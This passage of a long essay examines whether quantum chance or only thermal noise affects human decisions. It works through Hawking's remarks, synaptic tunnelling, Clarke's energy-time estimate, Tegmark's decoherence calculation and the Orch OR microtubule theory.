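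Hawking and Mlodinow then make the same argument as in the 1990 lecture. To predict a person's behaviour from physics, someone would need to know the initial state of a thousand trillion trillion molecules and solve about that many equations. They estimate that this would take a few billion years, so the prediction would come too late to use. People therefore use an effective theory instead. In chemistry, one of the book's examples, nobody can exactly solve the equations for complex atoms and molecules, but chemists can explain how substances react without following every detail. Hawking and Mlodinow say that we similarly use the effective theory that people have free will, and that psychology is the study of that will and the resulting behaviour. Economics adds the assumption that people compare their options and choose the best. Hawking and Mlodinow call it only moderately successful, since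 people often choose irrationally.

A reader who wrote to the website AskPhilosophers (2010) took Hawking and Mlodinow's book to claim that free will doesn't exist. The philosopher Jonathan Westphal replied that he hoped the reader had misdescribed the book, because the view was so obviously wrong. The book does call free will an illusion. But chemistry also leaves out the details of quantum physics, and nobody calls it an illusion for that reason. Hawking and Mlodinow also hold that when two models predict the same events accurately, neither is more real than the other. If the effective theory of free will predicted behaviour well, then by their own standard they would have little reason to call free will an illusion. Near the end of the book they write, more modestly, that any complex being has free will, but only as an effective theory, which amounts to admitting that we can't do the calculations.

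The book's account of quantum physics complicates the comparison with planets. Two chapters later, Hawking and Mlodinow write that quantum physics leads to "a new form of determinism", in which the laws fix the probabilities of various futures and pasts. They attribute these probabilities to a fundamental randomness in nature, whereas the probabilities for a dart thrown at a board come from ignorance.

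The new form of determinism fixes the probabilities of outcomes but not the outcomes themselves. The lamp wired to a Geiger counter is determined in this sense because its chance of lighting is fixed at one half, though nothing settles in advance whether it will light. A person whose every choice had even odds would be determined in the same sense. The new form of determinism is therefore compatible with almost any amount of chance in human decisions. To conclude that people are as determined as planets, Hawking and Mlodinow would have to show that the probabilities for human choices are close to 0 or 1.

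In the 1991 lecture, Hawking said that the motion of the planets is ultimately chaotic, though over a very long time. He was fairly sure that the Earth would not come close to Venus for a long time, but he couldn't rule it out a billion years from now. Orbits look determined because small disturbances take so long to grow. Whether a brain also looks determined in the second before a decision depends on how quickly disturbances grow there, and Hawking gives no estimate of this in the lectures or the book.

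### Whether the quantum effect is small

Hawking called quantum uncertainty a small effect in the brain because the energies there are low. He gave no calculation, and low energy alone doesn't make quantum effects small. The uncertainty principle, as Hawking later stated it in *Does God Play Dice* (1999), doesn't involve energy. The limit on how precisely a particle's position and speed can both be known depends only on its mass, so it is the same for slow and fast particles of equal mass.

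Lower energy can make quantum behaviour easier to see. A particle's wavelength is Planck's constant divided by its momentum, so it gets longer as the particle slows down. An electron with an energy of 100 electronvolts has a wavelength of about 0.12 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom. At 1 electronvolt, the wavelength is ten times as long. To observe atoms behaving like waves, physicists often cool them to within a tiny fraction of a degree of absolute zero.

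Hawking may have been thinking of his own work on black holes and the early universe. In the 1999 lecture, he said that gravity and quantum mechanics together produce a further kind of unpredictability, which could become significant in the early universe or in high-energy particle collisions. But other quantum effects don't require high energy. His conclusion about the brain could still be right, but supporting it would require comparing the quantum effect with the other disturbances in a neuron, above all heat.

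*The Grand Design* gives a different reason, which is that quantum effects generally become less apparent as objects get larger. Large collections of atoms, including people, don't spread out like waves when they pass through gaps, and Newton's laws describe their motion very accurately. This is also true of a Geiger counter, whose clicks depend on chance quantum events, so size alone doesn't show whether quantum chance makes a difference to human decisions.

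Hawking's remarks on sensitivity create a larger problem, because a few sentences after calling the quantum effect small, he said that the brain probably turns small changes into very large ones. Chaos doesn't create chance, but it can let a very small amount of chance affect a large outcome. If differences in the brain doubled every ten milliseconds (a figure chosen only for illustration), they would grow about a billionfold in 0.3 seconds, less time than many decisions take. Hawking mentioned sensitivity only as an obstacle to calculation. If he was right about it, he also needed to explain why it wouldn't magnify the quantum uncertainty he had just set aside.

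*Free Will and Falling Cats* (2024) agrees that calculating human behaviour from the fundamental equations is preposterous in practice. But it adds that quantum theory makes the initial state harder to know, and perhaps impossible to know even in theory.

Hawking made the low-energy remark while explaining why scientists can't predict people, and he may only have meant that quantum uncertainty is a minor obstacle compared with having to track 10²⁶ particles. A forecaster who can't even begin the calculation has no reason to worry about the limits quantum mechanics would place on the result. On this reading the remark is reasonable, but it concerns only the difficulty of prediction. It leaves open how often a different quantum event would have led to a different choice, and it is consistent with a brain that is very sensitive to such events.

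### Histories in which the war ended differently

The 1990 lecture also gives quantum chance a very large role in human affairs. Hawking used the uncertainty principle to explain how a simple theory could produce a universe full of trivial detail, down to Madonna's appearance on the cover of *Cosmopolitan*. In the very early universe everything was close together, so small uncertainties in position mattered a great deal and allowed several different early states. Each developed into its own history. Most of the histories are alike on the largest scale, but they differ in where the stars are and, even more, in what people do. In some, which have a low probability, the Nazis won the Second World War.

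Quantum chance in the early universe could have determined which history we live in, and everything since could have followed almost mechanically. Hawking said something close to this when he remarked that uncertainty matters less now that things are far apart. Such early chance doesn't contradict adequate determinism, which concerns the seconds or minutes before a decision.

But in the same lecture, Hawking also described a role for quantum chance after the early universe, in the evolution of life. He said that when early life reproduced, quantum uncertainty and the random motion of atoms due to heat caused copying errors. A few of these errors were beneficial and spread, which led in time to nervous systems and people. Such an error begins with a change in a single molecule and can end up in every member of a species. So Hawking accepted that living things can amplify microscopic chance,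 at least over generations. He didn't discuss whether a brain can do so within a second.

Hawking described all these histories and still ended the lecture by answering yes, everything is determined. The most charitable explanation is that the laws determine the whole family of histories and the probability of each, but not which one a given person will experience. His later lectures support this. In 1999 he pointed out that the wave function itself still develops without any chance, which he called "a kind of determinism", though not the sort Laplace envisaged. In 2002 he called it "determinism on a reduced level". His 1990 description of intelligent beings who live in histories where the war ended differently also resembles the many-worlds interpretation.

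Hawking seems to have held a stronger view at one time. In a passage from *A Brief History of Time* (1988) quoted on the website Counterbalance, he wrote that we could still imagine laws that determine events completely "for some supernatural being" able to observe the universe without disturbing it. By 1999 he thought that even God couldn't know both the position and the speed of a particle. He based this on experiments that test Bell's theorem, which he thought ruled out all hidden variables. The experiments are, however, consistent with Bohm's theory.

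### Whether Hawking held adequate determinism

Hawking doesn't use the phrase "adequate determinism" when he discusses determinism in these four lectures and the 2010 book, and the Information Philosopher page that defines the term doesn't mention him. He came closest to the wording in 1999, when he said that the laws of science appear deterministic "to a very good approximation". He was talking about virtual black holes, not brains. He thought these black holes, which are far smaller than an atomic nucleus, might swallow information at a very low rate.

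The quotations site WIST (2024) fairly summarises Hawking's conclusion in the 1990 lecture as being that the universe is deterministic but too complex to predict, so it is useful to act as though people have free will. This conclusion relies on the complexity of the calculation, while adequate determinism is about how little difference quantum chance makes.

Hawking's texts support the classical prediction reading of adequate determinism better than the other two, but only in a practical form. He thought that predicting what people will do requires psychology, economics or the everyday assumption that people choose freely, none of which involves quantum mechanics. The comparison with planetary orbits suggests near-certainty, but *The Grand Design* supports the comparison only by pointing out that the brain obeys physical laws, which the book also says fix only probabilities. Hawking's only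 support for the claim that quantum chance makes no difference to decisions is his remark about low energies, and his belief that the brain is chaotic counts against that claim.

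## How quantum uncertainty compares with heat at a synapse

The second premise of the argument for adequate determinism is that the direct effect of quantum indeterminacy at a synapse is small compared with the effect of heat. Hawking left out this comparison. Most of the relevant calculations come from a dispute over whether quantum mechanics gives the mind, or the soul, a way to influence the brain.

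### Beck and Eccles on transmitter release

In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that a quantum event triggers the release of neurotransmitter at synapses in the cerebral cortex. They also held that a conscious intention can alter the probability of release, according to Closer To Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse*. The mind would then influence the brain without exerting a force, because the release could have happened anyway.

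Beck and Eccles started from the fact that synapses are unreliable. *The causal consciousness* cites measurements in which a spike that reached a synapse released transmitter with a probability of only 0.16 to 0.30. According to *The beta-neurexin/neuroligin-1 interneuronal intrasynaptic adhesion is essential for quantum brain dynamics*, Beck thought this pointed to a quantum explanation. Physiologists also call transmitter release "quantal", but in a different sense that goes back to Bernard Katz's work on the junction between nerve and muscle, which *Exocytotic fusion pore under stress* describes. In that sense, a quantum is the transmitter contained in one vesicle.

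In Beck and Eccles's model, something must cross an energy barrier before the vesicle can open, and the arriving spike adjusts the barrier's height. Heat could supply enough energy to carry it over the top. The alternative is tunnelling, in which a particle reaches the far side of a barrier without enough energy to climb it. PSI's *Controlling tunnelling in methane loss from acetone ions by deuteration* compares this to a ball that rolls towards a hill too slowly to reach the top but turns up in the next valley. Beck and Eccles chose tunnelling because heat is hard to control, whereas changing the barrier can adjust the rate of tunnelling precisely.

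Whether tunnelling is plausible depends on what tunnels. For a simple barrier of width d, with a height V above the particle's energy, the probability of tunnelling through on one attempt is roughly

P ≈ e^(−2d√(2mV)/ħ)

where m is the particle's mass. The probability of getting over the top by heat is roughly e^(−V/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, and this doesn't depend on mass. The quantity kT is the typical thermal energy, about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Suppose, for illustration, that the barrier is 0.1 nanometres wide and V is ten times kT. Heat then carries a particle over about once in 22,000 attempts. A hydrogen atom tunnels through about once in seven billion attempts, and a particle six times as heavy does so less than once in 10²⁴.

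Beck and Eccles proposed that a quasi-particle with a mass of at most six hydrogen atoms does the tunnelling, according to *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023). A quasi-particle is a joint motion of many atoms that behaves mathematically like a single particle, but they didn't identify this one. Danko Georgiev and James Glazebrook later suggested the Davydov soliton, a packet of vibration that travels along a protein. In their version, it acts on the SNARE proteins, which zip together to pull the vesicle onto the membrane. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) puts the soliton's mass at about 5 per cent of a proton's. A particle that light would tunnel through the barrier in the example about once in 160 attempts, far more often than heat would carry it over.

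Tunnelling is possible if the particle is light enough, but that doesn't show that tunnelling triggers release. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* argues that the quantum description must involve tunnelling because the probability of release is less than one. But ordinary variation in calcium can also make release uncertain. *Astrocytes Optimize the Synaptic Transmission of Information* uses calcium concentration, without tunnelling, to model a synapse with a release probability of about 0.2. The distance between the calcium channels and the vesicle also strongly affects the probability of release, according to *Developmental and activity-dependent modulation of coupling distance between release site and Ca2+*.

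Georgiev's *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (2021) uses the unreliability of synapses to measure free will. It treats a release probability of 0.35 per spike as quantum chance and calculates 0.934 bits of free will per synapse per spike, or more than 96 terabytes a second for the whole cortex. The figure of 0.934 comes from Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, applied to a 35–65 split. But Georgiev defines free will so that only probabilities from fundamental laws count towards it, not those that reflect ignorance. By that definition, if the positions of calcium ions determine whether a vesicle opens, and those positions are determined too, the amount of free will is zero. The calculation therefore assumes that release is a quantum event and can't be evidence that it is.

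Either heat or tunnelling could explain a synapse that released more readily when warm. Crossing by heat speeds up sharply with warming, while pure tunnelling does not, but in the soliton model, thermal vibrations of the barrier make tunnelling more likely.

Adequate determinism conflicts only with Beck and Eccles's claim that tunnelling triggers release, because quantum chance would then determine which vesicles open, whether or not a mind could influence it. Their claim that a mind does influence it has a separate difficulty, because quantum mechanics fixes the probability of tunnelling in a given situation. A mind that regularly shifted that probability would produce frequencies that violate the Born rule.

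### Clarke's reply

In the best-known reply, *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014), the neuroscientist Peter Clarke considers whether a soul could affect a synapse while keeping its influence within the limits of Heisenberg uncertainty. He concludes that those limits are too narrow, even if the soul only has to alter one chemical bond in a calcium channel rather than move a vesicle. Altering the bond would change how much calcium enters the cell, which might determine whether a vesicle opens.

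Clarke's calculation uses a relation between energy and time that resembles the one between position and momentum:

ΔE · Δt ≥ ħ/2

He takes Δt to be how long the influence lasts, and ħ/(2Δt) to be the largest energy change that uncertainty could hide. If the influence lasts 10 milliseconds, that limit is about 5.3 × 10⁻³³ joules.

The magazine Discover quotes a different figure from Clarke's paper, 5.2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules for the same 10 milliseconds. This is a thousand times too large but correct for 10 microseconds, so the most likely explanation is that someone confused the two units. According to the same passage, this energy is about 200,000 times too small to disrupt a van der Waals interaction, a very weak attraction between molecules. That would make the interaction's strength about 10⁻²⁴ joules, but a weak one is nearer 10⁻²¹. The ratio should be about 200 million for 10 microseconds,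 or 200 billion for 10 milliseconds. Correcting the energy and the ratio strengthens Clarke's argument.

The typical thermal energy at body temperature is about 800 billion times the quantum energy uncertainty for 10 milliseconds. Clarke puts the gap at nine orders of magnitude, which again fits 10 microseconds. On either figure, ordinary molecular collisions disturb the channel far more than the soul could. Clarke adds that cells and neural circuits have powerful ways of resisting thermal noise, which must be more than enough to protect them from the much weaker quantum effect. He also rejects the idea that chaos could amplify the quantum effect, because it would presumably amplify the thermal noise as well.

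This is a strong argument against a soul that steers the brain in the way Clarke describes. The soul could steer only if its influence stood out from the noise, and heat would mask it. But adequate determinism requires that different quantum events would have led to the same choice. A tiny disturbance can make a difference without standing out from the noise, if heat has already brought a channel or a vesicle to the point where almost any disturbance would change what it does.

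According to Georgiev, the cortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. If each receives about one spike a second, there are about 10¹⁴ occasions a second on which a vesicle might or might not open. Suppose that a disturbance a trillionth the size of the thermal energy changes the outcome on about one occasion in a trillion. Quantum uncertainty would then change roughly a hundred releases every second, even on the figure for 10 milliseconds. That is a minute fraction of the total, and it may make no difference to anything the person does. But to show that it makes no difference, a defender of adequate determinism has to show that the brain doesn't amplify those hundred changes. The comparison with heat doesn't show this. Nor does Clarke's point that chaos amplifies both kinds of disturbance, because amplifying the thermal noise doesn't cancel the quantum part.

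Clarke's appeal to noise resistance also needs qualifying, because individual synapses that fail on most spikes are not very resistant to noise. Any protection the brain has from noise must come largely from circuits that combine many synapses.

### A calcium ion and its channel

Another proposal concerns the calcium ion itself. Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard (2005), in *Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology*, point out that calcium channels are less than a nanometre across at their narrowest. They argue that the uncertainty principle therefore forces a large spread in the ion's sideways velocity. The ion's wave function spreads out as it leaves the channel, so the ion may or may not reach the small site that triggers release. They conclude that the brain's quantum state splits in this way at trillions of nerve terminals. They accept that quantum effects in the brain "must be large"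 to matter, but when discussing the channel they don't compare the spread in velocity with the effect of heat.

That comparison takes only a few lines. A calcium ion has a mass of about 6.7 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. If the spread in its position is 0.1 nanometres, the smallest possible spread in its velocity along the same direction is

Δv = ħ/(2mΔx) ≈ 8 metres per second.

The spread due to heat is √(kT/m), or about 250 metres per second, which is about thirty times the quantum spread of 8 metres per second. Independent spreads combine by adding their squares, so the quantum spread makes the total only about 0.05 per cent wider than the thermal spread alone. If 0.1 nanometres is the full distance between two rigid walls instead of the standard deviation, the minimum quantum spread is about 50 metres per second, a fifth of the thermal one.

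Collisions with water molecules wipe out the sideways velocity the ion had in the channel within about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. An ion moving at 8 metres per second travels only about a ten-thousandth of a nanometre in that time. Where it ends up, tens of nanometres away, depends on the millions of collisions that follow. Schwartz and colleagues are right that its arrival at the trigger site is uncertain, but the narrowness of the channel accounts for almost none of the uncertainty. *Dembski, Decoherence and the brain* (The Panda's Thumb, 2005) adds that many other excitable tissues also have narrow calcium channels, including heart muscle, which beats regularly.

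These comparisons treat heat and quantum chance as separate sources of disturbance. Yurchenko (2022) does the same in *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates*, where he calls thermal noise classical and says it doesn't violate determinism. If the molecular collisions that cause thermal noise themselves involve quantum chance, the contrast is misleading.

The relative size of quantum and thermal motion depends heavily on mass. The table compares the quantum and thermal spreads in velocity along one direction, at body temperature, for objects whose position has a spread of 0.1 nanometres.

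| Object | Minimum quantum spread | Thermal spread | Thermal spread divided by quantum spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | 580 km/s | 69 km/s | 0.12 |
| Hydrogen nucleus | 320 m/s | 1,600 m/s | 5 |
| Calcium ion | 8 m/s | 250 m/s | 32 |
| Glutamate molecule (a common transmitter) | 2 m/s | 130 m/s | 61 |
| Synaptic vesicle, 40 nm across | 0.000016 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 23,000 |

A hydrogen nucleus in a chemical bond is confined to about 0.01 nanometres, much less than the table assumes. Its quantum spread in velocity is then about 3 kilometres per second, twice its thermal spread. So heat dominates the motion of vesicles, transmitter molecules and calcium ions, but not that of electrons or of hydrogen within molecules. Quantum mechanics also explains why molecules are stable, and a nucleus can have a wide spread of velocities for years while its molecule keeps the same shape. A wide spread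 therefore doesn't make every bonded hydrogen nucleus in the brain a source of chance.

### Stenger's rule of thumb

The physicist Victor Stenger used a quicker test for whether quantum mechanics matters to a moving particle. He multiplied the particle's mass, its speed and the distance it travels, and compared the product with Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If the product is much larger, the particle moves roughly as classical physics predicts. The test works because dividing the product by Planck's constant gives the number of the particle's wavelengths that fit into the distance.

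Stenger applied the test to transmitter molecules crossing the gap between two neurons and found that the product of mass, speed and distance was more than a hundred times Planck's constant. The product is about 1,700 times Planck's constant for a glutamate molecule moving at a typical thermal speed of 230 metres per second across a gap of 20 nanometres. This is good evidence that transmitter molecules don't spread across the gap like waves. The result is less clear inside a calcium channel, where a calcium ion moving 0.1 nanometres at 250 metres per second gives a product only about two and a half times Planck's constant.

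The rule covers how a particle travels, but not what set it moving. As with the lamp wired to a Geiger counter, a quantum event might come first, opening the vesicle before the transmitter molecules cross the gap classically.

### Problems with the energy estimate

Clarke's estimate depends on the time he chooses. Discover describes 10 milliseconds as the bare minimum for influencing a channel, but a channel may stay open for less than a millisecond, and calcium generally triggers release within a millisecond. The atomic movements that start a change in a protein's shape can be faster still. For a time of 10⁻¹³ seconds, the energy uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻²² joules. The thermal energy is still larger, but by a factor of roughly ten instead of nine or twelve orders of magnitude. At about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds the two are equal. Clarke's large ratios are therefore reliable only for an influence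 that has to act slowly.

The estimate is also based on a misuse of the relation between energy and time. In the standard derivation, ΔE is the spread of energies in a system's quantum state, and Δt is the time in which some measurable property changes appreciably. The inequality sets a lower limit on their product. It doesn't imply that a system can gain an energy of ħ/(2Δt) as long as it loses it again within Δt, or that quantum chance can't affect anything that involves more energy.

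Radioactive decay shows that the formula ħ/(2Δt) doesn't limit how much energy a quantum event can release. A carbon-14 nucleus survives for about 8,300 years on average. Putting that time into the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ joules, but the decay releases about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, some 10³² times as much. That energy was already stored in the nucleus, and quantum chance only determines when it comes out. A neuron also stores energy, in the uneven concentrations of ions across its membrane and in the proteins ready to fuse a vesicle, so a quantum event wouldn't have to supply the energy for a release in order to trigger it.

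Clarke's mistake is understandable, because the proposals he was answering make it too. In 1970 Eccles suggested that the mind could start a spike by shifting vesicles within the limits of the uncertainty principle. Burns (2012), who argues for psychokinesis, states the assumption openly in *The Action of Consciousness and the Uncertainty Principle*, writing that the minimum uncertainty in a measurement is also the maximum shift that consciousness can cause. She reports that in 1999 David Wilson examined several ways of starting a spike and found that none stayed within that limit. Vesicles, for instance, are far too heavy. Clarke's and Wilson's calculations therefore refute people who accept the limit, as Eccles did, but they don't limit what quantum chance can do in general. This objection doesn't apply to the velocity comparison for calcium, because that comparison doesn't use the relation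 between energy and time.

### Larger quantum effects

Clarke concedes that other forms of quantum indeterminacy can be much greater than Heisenberg uncertainty, but says nobody has shown that they play a role in the brain. Biologists have reported quantum effects elsewhere. Weingarten, Doraiswamy and Fisher (2016), in *A New Spin on Neural Processing*, mention energy transfer in photosynthesis and bird navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. In passages that Discover quotes, Clarke calls some of the data controversial and notes that molecular noise tends to destroy quantum coherence in living cells, a process called decoherence.

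This concession matters a great deal for the second premise, which concerns quantum indeterminacy in general. The figures for vesicles, transmitter molecules and calcium ions support the premise only for the motion of those objects. They don't cover the electrons and hydrogen nuclei inside the proteins that open channels and fuse vesicles, whose quantum motion can exceed their thermal motion. A single tunnelling event in such a protein might determine when the protein changes shape, and thousands of ions or transmitter molecules would move as a result.

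Experimenters could test whether hydrogen tunnelling triggers release by replacing the hydrogen with deuterium, a form of hydrogen twice as heavy. PSI notes that this substitution can suppress tunnelling. With the example barrier above, it would make tunnelling about 12,000 times rarer and leave the rate of crossing by heat almost unchanged. If vesicles opened just as often after the swap, hydrogen tunnelling would be an unlikely trigger, though electron tunnelling might still be one.

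## What decoherence removes and what it leaves

The third premise of the argument for adequate determinism is that decoherence makes neurons behave like classical objects. The calculations support this premise, and even leading defenders of quantum theories of the mind accept it for the firing of whole neurons. But it supports adequate determinism less than many people suppose, because an object that behaves classically can still behave randomly.

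### Superposition and interference

A quantum system with two possible states can also be in a superposition, a combination that gives each state an amplitude. Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, but positive and negative real numbers are enough to show the idea. By the Born rule, squaring a state's amplitude gives the probability of finding the system in that state. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel because they can have opposite signs.

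Suppose a physicist sends photons one at a time at a half-silvered mirror, steers the two possible paths back together at a second half-silvered mirror, and puts a detector at each of the two exits. A photon can reach either exit by two routes, each with an amplitude of size 1/2. The amplitudes for the two routes to an exit combine, which is called interference. If the paths are equally long, the amplitudes for the first exit have the same sign and add up to 1, while those for the second have opposite signs and add up to 0, so every photon arrives at the first detector.

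Now suppose that an atom beside one of the paths changes state whenever a photon goes by. The surroundings then hold a record of the route, and the amplitudes no longer combine. The physicist squares each one separately and adds the results, which gives a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 at each exit. This is decoherence, and here it makes a certain outcome uncertain.

Physicists record both the probabilities and the capacity for interference in a table called a density matrix. Here is one for a neuron in a superposition that gives it a 30 per cent chance of firing, before and after decoherence.

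| | Before: fires | Before: does not fire | After: fires | After: does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fires** | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **Does not fire** | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The diagonal entries, 0.30 and 0.70, are the probabilities. The off-diagonal entries, 0.46, are the product of the two amplitudes, and interference depends on them. Decoherence reduces the off-diagonal entries to zero and does not change the diagonal entries.

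The matrix on the right would also describe a biased coin that someone has already tossed and covered with a cup, which is probably why decoherence can seem to turn quantum chance into ordinary ignorance. The covered coin already has one side up, but decoherence does not establish a corresponding fact about the neuron. Whether there is one anyway depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

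### Tegmark's calculation

*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (1999), gives the standard estimate of how fast decoherence happens in the brain. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have those ions both inside and outside the cell. Tegmark modelled an axon ten centimetres long and ten micrometres thick, with a thousandth of its surface free of insulation. About a million ions have to cross the membrane to change the voltage by a tenth of a volt. Each ion's positions inside and outside the cell are about ten nanometres apart, roughly the thickness of the membrane.

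Anything that reacts differently to an ion inside the cell and an ion outside it will destroy the superposition. Tegmark considered three such disturbances:

- **Collisions with other ions** destroy it in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.
- **Collisions with water molecules** also take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.
- **The electrical pull of nearby ions** takes about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

The collisions destroy the superposition so quickly because a single one is enough. A water molecule at body temperature has a wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, hundreds of times smaller than the distance between the ion's two positions, so its path after the collision depends on which side of the membrane the ion is on. A single ion would keep its superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, a collision with any one of them is enough, so the time is a million times shorter.

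Neural processes take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, at least sixteen orders of magnitude longer than Tegmark's estimate of the decoherence time for a neuron. The estimate is crude, and Tegmark accepts that different assumptions about the neuron could shift it by a few orders of magnitude, but no plausible change would make the two timescales comparable. For microtubules, protein tubes inside the cell that some theorists connect with consciousness, Tegmark estimates a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds.

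Some physicists had thought parts of the brain might be isolated enough to avoid decoherence. Tegmark suspects they confused decoherence with friction. A water molecule that hits a much heavier dust grain carries off only a tiny fraction of the grain's momentum, but nearly all the information about where the grain is. Decoherence is therefore faster than friction by about the ratio of the two masses, and an object that moves almost freely can still lose coherence at once.

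### Chance without coherence

In Tegmark's calculation, the factor that suppresses the off-diagonal entries is the same whatever state the ions are in, so a neuron with an even chance of firing decoheres as fast as one that is almost certain to fire. The calculation therefore can't show that firing is nearly certain.

Tegmark's paper includes an undetermined choice, in which a person counts silently to three and then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. The example follows an earlier version of Henry Stapp's argument about calcium ions, in which the network of neurons is so sensitive to the ions' positions that it develops into a superposition of different patterns of activity. Tegmark gives smiling and frowning a probability of one half each. Decoherence removes the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix before the superposition has finished forming, but it leaves both probabilities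 on the diagonal. Tegmark assumed this sensitivity for illustration and didn't try to show that brains have it. If they do, decoherence doesn't make the decision any less a matter of chance.

Tegmark advises people who simulate neural networks to continue with "business as usual". They can ignore quantum coherence, although they may need a random number generator to determine when some neurons fire. This supports the classical-prediction reading of adequate determinism, but not the claims that choices are nearly certain or that quantum events make no difference to them.

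Decoherence removes interference but leaves the probabilities of the different outcomes, which the popular definition of adequate determinism overlooks when it says decoherence makes quantum chance negligible. Decoherence explains why nobody sees a planet interfere with itself, but the planet's orbit is predictable because the planet is so heavy that the probabilities on the diagonal of its density matrix are all concentrated around one path. A Geiger counter decoheres just as thoroughly, and its next click is still a matter of chance. For a neuron close to its threshold, the probabilities could be divided between firing and not firing, and only a calculation of the diagonal would show whether they are.

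A similar mistake appears in discussions that never use the term "adequate determinism". Ghose (2024) writes in *Derivation of a Schrödinger Equation for Single Neurons Through Stochastic Neural Dynamics* that physicists and neuroscientists have traditionally dismissed quantum mechanics as irrelevant to neurons because neurons lose coherence. That is reasonable if interference is the only relevant quantum effect, but not if quantum chance also matters.

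Coherence doesn't imply chance either, since a quantum computer relies on coherence and can still give an almost certain answer. Whether the brain preserves coherence is therefore a separate question from whether choices are undetermined, though several supporters of brain-coherence theories hope to answer both.

### Quantum equations for neurons

Some recent papers mostly use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe ordinary noise, though they appear to claim that neurons hold superpositions of firing and not firing.

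Ghose, for example, begins with a classical random walk. Each excitatory input moves the membrane voltage a step towards the threshold, and each inhibitory input moves it a step away. Ghose then uses a method that Edward Nelson published in 1966 to rewrite the equations for this walk in the form of the Schrödinger equation, which governs the wave function in quantum mechanics. A new constant, which depends on the noise in the membrane, replaces Planck's constant. The square of the resulting "wave function" is just the probability that the membrane has a particular voltage. Since the derivation starts from classical noise, it can't be evidence that the noise is quantum. *Quantum-like modeling in biology with open quantum systems and instruments* (2020) likewise describes a neuron as a superposition of "quiescent" and "firing" to represent uncertainty about what it will do.

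News coverage has blurred the distinction. Physics World's *Quantum behaviour in brain neurons looks theoretically possible* (2025) covered work of this kind by Ghose and the neuroscientist Dimitris Pinotsis. But Ghose and Pinotsis (2025) write in *Testing quantum-like markers in neural dynamics* that "there is no evidence for fundamental quantum effects at the neural level" and that they use the word "quantum" for the structure of their equations. They propose two experiments. One would measure small voltage fluctuations in cultured neurons to see whether a classical or a quantum-like formula fits them better. The other would guide a single axon along a narrow channel and time the arrival of signals at electrodes 100 to 1,000 micrometres away. If signals travel at a fixed speed with random reversals, some arrivals should cluster at the earliest possible time, whereas ordinary diffusion would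 spread the arrivals out. Both experiments could improve models of neurons, but neither would show whether quantum chance causes the noise.

Onur Pusuluk, a physicist at Kadir Has University in Istanbul, makes a bolder suggestion in an April 2026 preprint. As Discover Magazine describes it, two neurons with the same voltage, ion concentrations and temperature might still differ in a way that no instrument could detect, leaving one ready to fire again sooner. The article acknowledges that neuroscience already has good explanations for such differences, such as a slightly overactive pump.

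In *The collapse of the wave function as the mediator of free will*, Loboguerrero (2025) proposes that ion channels in special "prime neurons" are in a superposition of open and closed until a person's will settles which it is. An open channel lets thousands of ions through, so the superposition would decohere almost at once. Decoherence alone doesn't defeat the proposal, because the channel might still open or stay shut by chance. But Loboguerrero accepts that in ordinary matter the result would be purely random, and therefore introduces a hypothetical "soul/spirit particle", for which there is no evidence, to bring it under the person's control.

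### The microtubule theory

The best-known theory that requires lasting coherence is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. It concerns microtubules, which are hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres across, made of the protein tubulin, that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. They propose that tubulin molecules enter superpositions of different shapes and that these superpositions carry out a quantum computation across many neurons. The computation ends when the difference between the superposed arrangements of mass reaches a limit that Penrose bases on gravity, and the superposition collapses. In their theory, this collapse is a moment of consciousness.

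Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, puts these moments about 25 milliseconds apart and connects them with choice. On this account, each collapse selects microtubule states that influence whether neurons fire and so control behaviour. As evidence, Hameroff cites recordings from awake animals in which the firing threshold of cortical neurons varied widely from spike to spike. That variation shows that firing depends on more than the voltage at the trigger point, but it doesn't show that microtubules are the other factor.

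If Orch OR is right, a different collapse could have led to a different action, so the no-difference reading of adequate determinism is false. But choices might still be determined. Hameroff attributes the result of each collapse to "non-computable influences" in the geometry of spacetime, which no computer program could reproduce. A non-computable process can still allow only one outcome from each starting state.

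For Orch OR to work, coherence has to last for tens of milliseconds, more than eleven orders of magnitude longer than Tegmark's 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, replied that Tegmark had calculated the wrong thing. They agree that superpositions of neural firing are unlikely but say that their theory doesn't use them. For microtubules, Tegmark had modelled a kink, a change in electrical orientation that travels along the tube, in two places at once, whereas Orch OR involves superposed protein shapes.

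Hagan and colleagues made three changes to Tegmark's formula. They reduced the distance between the superposed positions from 24 nanometres to about the size of an atomic nucleus, replaced the kink's net charge with the weaker field of a molecule that is positive at one end and negative at the other, and allowed for the way the surrounding water weakens electrical forces. The calculated decoherence time rose to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They reached 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds by also assuming that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the nearby water, which keeps disturbances further away. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply might maintain coherence, as a laser's power supply does.

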